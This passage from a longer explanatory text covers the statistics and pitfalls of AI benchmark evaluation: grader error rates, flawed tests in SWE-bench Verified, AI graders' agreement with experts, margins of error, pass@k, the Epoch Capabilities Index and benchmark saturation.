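
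This matters most for rare and dangerous abilities, because a model that seldom succeeds produces mostly wrong answers, any of which the grader may pass by mistake. A model without the ability would appear to succeed 10% of the time. If the true success rate rose from 0% to 2%, the observed rate would rise only from 10% to 11.7%, which an evaluator could easily mistake for noise. Yet an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts at a 2% success rate would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

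A grader can also be too strict. If it passes half of the correct answers and no wrong ones, a model that answers 5% of questions correctly will score 2.5%, which still shows that the model can succeed. But if the grader rejects every solution that uses an unexpected method, a model that always uses such a method will score zero. A developer could then cite that score as evidence that the model is safe.

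### How a bug becomes a test item

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, has had both kinds of mistake. Its items come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, report bugs as *issues* and propose changes as *pull requests*. *SWE-bench* (2023) reports that its builders collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. They kept only accepted pull requests that resolved an issue, changed the project's test files and made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks, according to *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026).

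One item comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reported that a function called `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the programmer who fixed it added a test with that expression. The agent receives the user's report and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. After the agent edits the code, the grader runs two sets of tests. The *fail-to-pass* tests check whether the bug is gone, and the *pass-to-pass* tests check that the rest of the program still works. The grader accepts the agent's change, or *patch*, only if every test passes.

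The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so the tests can fail other correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. According to the issue, the program ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test required a warning with particular wording, which the programmers had chosen in a discussion that the agent couldn't see.

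To remove such items, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three people checked each task, and it was excluded if any of them raised a serious objection. The developers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3% in all. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the removed tasks had been impossible.

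### Tests that rejected correct fixes

The screening missed many faults. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed.

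In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. A correct patch that used a different name would fail before the test checked anything. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that the task description left out. One SymPy fix had resolved three issues, and its tests checked all three, but the agent was told about only one.

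The audited tasks were chosen because they were likely to be flawed, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. But about 82 of them were flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks even if all the others are sound. This is well above Epoch AI's estimate.

If those 82 tasks were truly impossible, no model could score above about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for progress. A model could still pass an unfair test if it had seen the original fix in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning referred to a parameter called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the description didn't mention. The model had apparently learned about it from the project's release notes.

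Every model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce an original fix or specific details of a task description. The company concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark rather than programming ability. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were also broken. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that missed part of the requested work, so incomplete fixes could pass.

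### Tests that accepted bad fixes

SWE-bench Verified also has lenient tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that its grader runs only the test files that the original programmer changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the program.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used language models to write additional tests. They first looked for code that a fix affected but the existing tests never ran. Then they generated plausible but faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and wrote new tests to catch them. Of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests, 19.78% failed the strengthened tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

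If the new tests are right and the old ones never rejected a correct patch, the error formula gives the share of the top agent's wrong patches that had passed:

$$b = \frac{0.788 - 0.622}{1 - 0.622} \approx 44\%$$

Almost half of this agent's faulty patches passed, even though only about one in five of its passing patches was faulty.

Some of the new tests may be too strict. In one task, the agent had to change how a program passes a database password to another program. Yu and colleagues count 25 patches as wrong for not handling non-text passwords, such as numbers. The issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords. They argue that a correct patch must convert them anyway, but an auditor using OpenAI's standards might say the test requires extra work.

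METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, avoided the question of what to test by asking software maintainers to judge patches. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and decided whether they would accept each one, without knowing who or what had written it. They also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

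Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug. Yu and colleagues' tests could catch only faults that change how a program behaves, which may partly explain why the maintainers rejected a larger share of patches.

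METR's study shows that a score of 60% on the benchmark didn't mean that maintainers would accept 60% of a model's patches. METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems with style. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind today's best models.

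METR also had maintainers review a sample of patches that had failed the tests, and they found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. That seems low given OpenAI's audit, but the audit examined the tests rather than the patches, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad for other reasons. The sample is also so small that the true share of such issues could be as high as about 19%.

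### How often AI graders agree with experts

For most tasks, program tests give the same result each time. AI graders can be nearly as consistent. *Rubricon* (2026) compared four of them with experts on more than 3,400 answer-criterion pairs. The best, GPT-5 mini, gave consistent verdicts on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. But consistency doesn't prove accuracy, because a grader that passed every answer would be 100% consistent.

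Agreement with experts is often lower. *LexRubric* (2026) had three legal experts and an AI grader mark the same answers to 50 legal tasks. On average, the grader agreed with an expert on 79.36% of the criteria. Since two graders will sometimes agree by luck, researchers often also report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

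Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.589, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the criteria. *LexRubric* treats this as good enough for large-scale assessment. That may be true for ranking models whose scores are far apart, but a grader that disagrees with experts on one criterion in five could easily misstate how often a model succeeds at something rare.

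Using several AI graders doesn't remove the need for people. *Agreement Without Alignment* reports that clarifying a rubric without any human marks made AI graders agree more with one another, but not with humans. The graders may be making the same mistakes. Disagreement can still be a useful warning. In other work the paper cites, removing the criteria that AI graders disagreed about brought their marks closer to those of people.

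*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using AI graders on essays, biology tasks and responses to harmful requests. The simplest method, giving the grader one complete rubric, worked best and reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with basic AI graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria generally did worse, although earlier work cited in *Agreement Without Alignment* found that asking about each criterion separately tended to help. Evaluators therefore have to find out which approach works for their task.

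In a small pilot, RAND's best automated grader sometimes matched or outperformed non-specialists at less than a thousandth of the cost, but that is a low standard for the riskiest subjects. Dev and colleagues cite earlier evidence that AI graders' marks correlate poorly with experts' in specialised fields, and advise benchmark builders to check their graders against experts before using them.

AI graders have known biases. They tend to give their own writing higher marks, and the order of two answers can affect which one they rate higher. An answer's length and style may also affect its mark. A developer that uses one of its own models to grade the others could therefore inflate their scores unintentionally.

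### Correcting the score with human marks

Defenders of AI graders can reply that a known error rate is easy to correct. If people mark a sample of the same answers, the evaluator can estimate $a$ and $b$ and solve the error formula for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} - b}{a - b}$$

If a grader passes 95% of correct answers ($a$) and 10% of wrong ones ($b$), an observed rate of 14.25% is corrected to (0.1425 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 5%. The method dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to correct estimates from imperfect screening tests. Lee and colleagues adapted it to AI graders and added confidence intervals that allow for errors in the human-marked sample. In one of their examples, the grader passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the observed rate is 30%, so the corrected rate is zero. Getting an interval less than 10 percentage points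 wide would take about 200 human-marked answers.

But if people mark 200 answers anyway, the evaluator could just count how many are correct. Lee and colleagues worked out when adding an AI grader gives a more precise estimate than that count, assuming that it can mark an unlimited number of further answers. If the grader is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, its accuracy must be above about 85%. Even at 95% accuracy, it helps only when the true share of correct answers is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven AI graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition for improving precision, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

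This is a problem for tests of rare abilities. Suppose a model's true rate of correct answers is 5%, and people mark 200 randomly chosen answers. Estimating the rate from those marks alone gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. Using the same marks to correct the results of the AI grader from the table gives a margin of nearly 5 points, so the evaluator could only just rule out a true rate of zero.

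For rare abilities, it may be better to have experts check every answer the AI grader passes. Out of 1,000 answers, the same grader would pass about 143, of which 95 would be wrong. Experts could remove those 95 without reading the other 857 answers. They would miss the two or three correct answers the grader failed, so they should also check a sample of the failures.

The correction can also mislead because a grader may judge one model's answers more accurately than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with $J = a - b$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes wrong answers as often as correct ones. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Because the correction divides by $J$, a low $J$ can turn a small error in the estimated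 rates into a large error in the score. In the biology test, using one correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

An evaluator can avoid this by collecting human marks for each model separately, though this costs more. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests a related method called prediction-powered inference. The basic version takes the AI grader's average mark for a model and adds the average difference between human and AI marks on a sample of that model's answers. Fiedler found that a refined version was more reliable in simulations than a shared correction.

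### What automation leaves out

Even with all these corrections, automatic grading may change what gets tested. Benchmark builders prefer tasks that a program can mark, so they may neglect abilities that matter more. SWE-bench kept only about 2.5% of the pull requests collected for it, partly because each one needed suitable tests. Work on a program's overall design, or a discussion with users about what they need, rarely comes with a test that fails before the work and passes afterwards. Even on the tasks that remained, the grader did not check whether the code was readable, which mattered to METR's maintainers.

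The Network accepts this objection. It warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what is easy to score rather than what they want to know, and it advises them to treat automating as a separate decision that they have to justify.

Human grading also has costs and errors. METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the human fixes that their projects had already accepted. Each legal expert in *LexRubric* cost about $1.50 per task, which is affordable for 50 tasks but adds up when an evaluator compares many models over several runs. Relying on expert panels would also make it hard to keep up the frequent scoring that sped up work on DARPA's shared tasks.

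The objection limits what a high score can prove, but it isn't a reason to abandon automatic grading. It matters more when the automatic check covers only one part of a larger job than when it covers nearly everything that counts, as with a formal proof. For partly checked work, the Network suggests using automatic grading as a first screen alongside regular human review. OpenAI went further with GDPval, a benchmark in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each answer as a whole. OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

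## From marks to a score with known uncertainty

Even if the grader marks every answer correctly, the score depends on which items the builders happened to include and which answers the model happened to give. A model that scores 80% on 500 items might have scored 77% or 83% on another 500 of the same kind. Without a margin of error, nobody can tell whether a gap of a few points between two models' scores, or between a model's score and a danger threshold, is just due to chance.

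### The margin around a score

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the margins for held-out tests, holds for any marks between 0 and 1 and is therefore cautious. With marks of 0 or 1 and a few hundred items, evaluators can get a tighter estimate from the *standard error*, the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy. For a score $p$ on $n$ independent items, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

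A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the margin is 3.5 points either way, compared with 6.1 from Hoeffding's formula. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The standard error formula is for one model fixed in advance, so choosing the best of many requires the wider margins given earlier.

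The formula also assumes that each item is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 500 items are 100 passages with five questions each. If a model that understands a passage gets all five questions right, and otherwise gets all five wrong, the test has only 100 independent results, and the margin grows from 3.5 to 7.8 points. Most cases lie somewhere in between. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, borrows a correction from the social sciences (he is not the Miller who rebuilt SQuAD's test set). Let $T_c$ be the number of marks by which the model beat or missed its own average on passage $c$. An average of 80% corresponds to four marks out of five, so $T_c$ is 1 for a passage with five right answers and −4 for a passage with none. The corrected standard error is

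$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c T_c^2}$$

In the example, 80 passages have a value of 1 and 20 have a value of −4, so the standard error is $\sqrt{400}/500$, or 4 points, and the margin is 7.8 points. The more often a model gets questions on the same passage right or wrong together, the larger the standard error. Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks.

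| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error, groups ignored | Standard error, groups counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (arithmetic problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

By this measure, DROP's 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Miller notes that Meta's Llama 3 report, one of the few to include confidence intervals, did not account for such groups, so its intervals for reading benchmarks are probably too narrow.

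### These items, or all items of the kind

Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of items and part from the model's own inconsistency. Let $x_i$ be the model's chance of getting item $i$ right, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of its marks on that item if it answers again and again. If the model answers every item $K$ times, the variance of its score is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \text{mean}(\sigma_i^2)/K}{n}$$

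Repeating the questions shrinks only the second term. How much this helps depends on the model. The table gives, for example, the 95% margins on 500 items for two invented models, each with a true accuracy of 80%.

| Model | Accuracy on these 500 items, one answer each | Accuracy on all items of the kind, one answer each | These items, ten answers each | All items, ten answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
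| Always solves the same 400 items | none | ±3.5 | none | ±3.5 |
| Has an 80% chance on every item | ±3.5 | ±3.5 | ±1.1 | ±1.1 |

An evaluator who collects one answer per item can't tell these models apart. Miller advises against removing the inconsistency by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always give its most probable answer. In one of his examples, a model's chances of success on true/false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero every chance becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between items. The total variance is then the same as for one ordinary answer per item, and collecting more answers per item no longer reduces it. The score can also change, and in another of his examples it rises from 67% to 75%.

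NIST bases its statistical guidance on the difference between the two kinds of accuracy in the table. The guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3), calls them *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*. Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the marks by $\sqrt{n}$ without saying which of the two they mean. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the document, that margin is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

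Keller and colleagues also tried a method that is common in other sciences, the *generalized linear mixed model*. In its simplest form it describes the chance $p_{mi}$ that language model $m$ solves item $i$ as

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the language model's ability and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, whose width $\tau$ it estimates from the data. Averaging a language model's chance of success over the whole curve, including difficulties that no item in the benchmark happens to have, gives its generalized accuracy.

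They applied the method to 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual version of MMLU). It gave accuracies similar to plain averages, with narrower margins of error. Some pairs of models differed clearly on the fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of questions, so a developer could truthfully report a significant lead on a benchmark even though the lead might vanish on new questions.

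Chemistry questions had the highest estimated difficulty in GPQA Diamond for the 22 models. The difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned were only weakly related to these estimates. The models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, models were more consistent when given the same question again than on the argument task, but their success varied more from question to question.

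The narrower margins depend on more assumptions, such as the bell curve. NIST points out that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. However, they can't check whether the items represent the intended population. Generalized accuracy on GPQA Diamond, for example, applies to questions that would pass its builders' filter, not to graduate-level science in general.

### Comparing two models

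Suppose model A scores 80% on the 500 items and model B scores 77%. Both models answered the same questions, so an easy selection of items would have raised both scores. The evaluator can remove much of this shared effect by comparing the marks item by item. If the evaluator instead treats the scores as separate measurements, the margin of error for the difference is 5.1 points, and A's 3-point lead looks like noise.

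| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 370 | 30 |
| **A wrong** | 15 | 85 |

The lead comes entirely from the 45 items on which the models differ. If $d$ is the share of such items and $g$ the gap between the scores, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09-0.03^2}{500}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

The margin falls to 2.6 points, so A's true lead probably lies between 0.4 and 5.6 points. If the models had differed on 145 items with the same scores, the margin would have been 4.7 points and the lead inconclusive. Readers therefore can't settle such a comparison from published scores alone, and Miller asks developers to report the paired differences as well.

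Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show that counting benchmark wins can mislead. Dreadnought wins two of three benchmarks by about three points each, but the only statistically significant difference is Galleon's 2.5-point lead on the third, MATH, which has 5,000 problems. Miller suggests that a careful analyst would tend to favour Galleon instead. That goes a little too far, because HumanEval's 164 problems are too few to settle which model is better at programming, and the confidence interval still includes a Dreadnought lead of up to seven points.

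Evaluators can work out in advance how many items they need. Under Miller's assumptions, they need 969 independent items for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. He recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. The 969 figure assumes the evaluator knows the model's exact chance of success on each item. With one sampled answer per item and the amount of inconsistency he assumes elsewhere, his formula gives about 3,900. For a benchmark of 198 items, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest gap evaluators could reliably detect would be 13.2 points with one answer per item and 7.5 with ten. Scores near the top of the scale vary less, so smaller gaps are detectable there, but a lead of one or two questions is still weak evidence that one model is better.

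### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators can also use repeated answers to estimate how likely a model is to solve an item at least once, or every time, in several attempts. If its chance of solving the item is $p$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, known as *pass@k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is $p^k$. At a success rate of 20%, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success and a 0.03% chance of five.

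Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, matters to a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works, or to an attacker who can retry after each failure. A clinic that acts on every answer cares about the chance that all k attempts succeed. Together, the two measures can also distinguish models that have the same average score.

| Model with an average of 20% | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
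|---|---|---|
| Has a 20% chance on every item | 67% | 0.03% |
| Always solves the same fifth of the items | 20% | 20% |

Evaluators don't know $p$, and putting the observed success rate into the formula for pass@k gives estimates that are too low on average. They can instead make $n$ attempts, at least as many as $k$, and count the successes $c$. Among all the ways of choosing $k$ of those attempts, the share that contains at least one success is

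$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With $c=2$ successes in $n=10$ attempts and $k=5$, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimated chance of at least one success is 78%. The estimated chance that all five attempts succeed is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which is zero here. The evaluator computes the estimate for each item and then averages over the benchmark.

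With few attempts, these estimates are rough. If an evaluator makes exactly five attempts to estimate pass@5, one lucky answer moves an item's score from 0% to 100%. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) found that pass@k often gives unstable rankings for this reason. They propose instead estimating each model's underlying success rate, with a range of plausible values, and ranking two models only when the ranges justify it.

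Pass@k is also unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options has a 76% chance of finding the right answer at least once in five attempts.

### Correcting for guesses

Guessing inflates ordinary scores as well. If a model knows the answer to a share $p$ of questions with $m$ options and guesses evenly on the rest, it scores $s = p + (1-p)/m$ on average. Solving for $p$ gives

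$$p = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

On GPQA, where each question has four options, correcting for guessing lowers the outsiders' score from 34% to 12% and the experts' from 65% to 53%. The correction also widens the margin of error, by a third with four options. It never changes the order of models on a single benchmark, but it matters when someone averages multiple-choice scores with scores on tasks where a guess earns nothing, or asks whether a low score shows any knowledge.

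The correction for guessing rests on the crude assumption that every answer is either known or guessed at random from all the options. A model that can rule out two options does better than random guessing, and the correction counts its partial knowledge of many questions as complete knowledge of some. A model with a firm misconception may do worse than chance.

### When every attempt fails

The standard error breaks down at the ends of the scale. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if failure were certain forever. A better approach is to ask how high the true success rate $p$ could be without making 100 failures in a row implausible. The chance of $n$ independent failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

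$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. After 100 failures the true rate could be as high as about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. Someone who makes another $n$ attempts at the highest rate that the failures allow has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred failed break-ins in a test therefore can't exclude a likely success among the next hundred.

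The attempts must be independent, and repeated runs on the same few tasks are not. Five runs on each of 20 hacking exercises make 100 attempts, but only 20 results for estimating how many exercises of this kind the model could solve. If it fails them all, it might still solve about 14% of similar exercises. The bound also applies to perfect scores, so a model that answers all 100 questions correctly may still have an error rate of up to 3%.

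### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

A score of 60% may be impressive on a hard benchmark and poor on an easy one. If every model took every test, evaluators could compare them directly, but most models have scores on only a few. *Item response theory*, developed for school exams, solves this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of those who take them from the same data. Land and Bikel used it to find faulty answer keys. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to whole benchmarks, with the formula

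$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%.

An invented example with all slopes equal to 1 shows how the linking works. Model X was tested only on an easy benchmark and model Z only on a hard one, and each scored 50%. Model Y was tested on both and scored 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one.

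1. Set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0. X scored 50% on it, so X's capability is also 0.
2. Y's 73% on the easy benchmark corresponds to a capability of 1, because $\sigma(1) = 0.73$.
3. Y's 27% on the hard benchmark means that Y is one unit below its difficulty, because $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. The difficulty is therefore 2.
4. Z scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so Z's capability is 2.

Z is thus two units ahead of X, though they have no test in common, and the formula predicts that Z would score 88% on the easy benchmark. Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions come closest to all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, because shifting or stretching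 the whole scale leaves every predicted score unchanged.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the slopes by comparing two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of nearly equal capability more sharply, but only within a narrow range.

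Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so five points are roughly four months of progress. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 169, Astra's expected score would be 50%. Fable's would be 60% if the benchmark had WeirdML's slope and 74% if it had ARC-AGI's.

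That month Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian calculation, which gives a range of plausible scores for every model and lets Epoch estimate the chance that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

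These probabilities assume that a single number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They made the assumption to see whether the simplest version would be informative, and it explained an average of 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while on GeoBench, which tests image understanding, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

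Faults in the data also affect the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering scores and may tune their models to popular benchmarks. It runs its own tests and collects independent ones to limit selective reporting, but combining the scores doesn't remove errors that affect many benchmarks in the same direction. A model's index score can also shift slightly when new results are added, even if its own benchmark results haven't changed.

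Under the formula, a score of 100% implies unlimited capability, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. If it used 99.99% instead, that one score would imply a capability 11 points higher at ARC-AGI's slope. A model's other results reduce this effect, but Tim H (2026) identifies the choice as a weakness of the new method in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. More models reach 100% every year.

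A steady rise on the index doesn't prove that progress is steady, either. METR measures models by their *time horizon*, the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks would take a person. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. A straight line on the index is therefore an exponential curve in time horizon, and benchmark scores alone don't show which describes progress better. A high ECI also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and neither met the standard expected of an employee.

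### When a benchmark stops separating models

At ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, the formula predicts 99.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 99.8% for Claude Fable 5.2. The models still differ in capability, but both scores are so close to 100% that the benchmark can barely show it. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to reach this state, called *saturation*, within one to three years.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, they call the benchmark *stagnated*, since a better kind of model may separate the field again. To measure this, they take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ and compare the gap with its standard error:

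$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index $S$ is 1 when the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth scored 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so $R$ is 0.30 and $S$ is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call an $S$ of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high.

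The formula divides by $\sqrt{n}$ where the usual standard error divides by $n$, so the 500 problems count as only 22. The researchers did this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With the usual formula, MATH-500 would have an index of 0.14, which counts as low, although a one-point gap would still be within the 95% margin. When the researchers recalculated every benchmark that way, only 18% kept their original label, out of five possible labels. The order of the benchmarks, from most to least saturated, changed much less.

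Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The index measures only how close together the top models' scores are, so some of these 29 are stagnated rather than saturated by the paper's own definition. LiveBench, for instance, has an index of 0.99 though its top scores are around 79%. Humanity's Last Exam, whose top five scores spanned 11.4 points, has an index of only 0.22.

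Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that chance could explain. When all the factors were analysed together, age and number of items had the most consistent relation to saturation. The result for size partly follows from the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error and thus a lower saturation index for the same gap in scores. It is still useful in practice, because a larger test can separate models that a smaller one can't. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Multiple-choice and free-answer benchmarks saturated about equally often.

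### Whether secrecy delays saturation

The study's most surprising claim is that private test sets gave no protection. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026), a set of conference slides on the study, lists their protective value among the myths it refutes. If private test sets also gave no protection against contamination, it would be hard to justify the effort that evaluators put into sealed answers and secure enclaves.

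The evidence is very thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If 29 of the 60 are saturated, four chosen at random will all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, the best possible result for secrecy, a simple count would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Comparing the exact index values uses more information, but with only four private benchmarks, the study's failure to find an effect still doesn't rule out a sizeable benefit.

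Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether keeping answers secret works. Models can reach 97% on a public benchmark by memorising its answers, or on a private one by learning the subject, and the index would be the same in both cases. Evaluators keep answers secret so that a high score reflects ability, not to keep scores low. Akhtar and colleagues write that saturation is neutral, and welcome when it reflects real mastery. They are right to advise builders not to rely on privacy to keep a benchmark useful for longer, because a private test also becomes too easy once models improve.

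In a recent example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. A later model can beat that score by at most two points, however much better it is at mathematics. By then AI had also helped to solve problems that had no answers to leak, so real improvement must explain at least part of the score. But OpenAI has had access to most of FrontierMath's problems, and the spread of the top scores can't show how much that access contributed. Scores on the problems that Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI would be a better guide.

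## What a score says about a capability

If a benchmark's items stayed secret, its key and grader are correct and its margin of error is narrow, the score reliably records what a model did on one test. People who buy or regulate models want to know what the model can do elsewhere. Inferring that from the score depends on the last premise of the argument, that the tasks represent the capability and that the model performed as well as it could on them.

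### Why a failure proves less than a success

A *capability* is what a model can do under stated conditions, while its *performance* is what it did on one occasion. The definition of capability includes the conditions because what a model can do depends on them. A model that gets 347 × 286 wrong unaided may get it right every time with a calculator. Similarly, a model that can find a bug in ten attempts for $50 may not be able to find it on the first attempt for a few cents.

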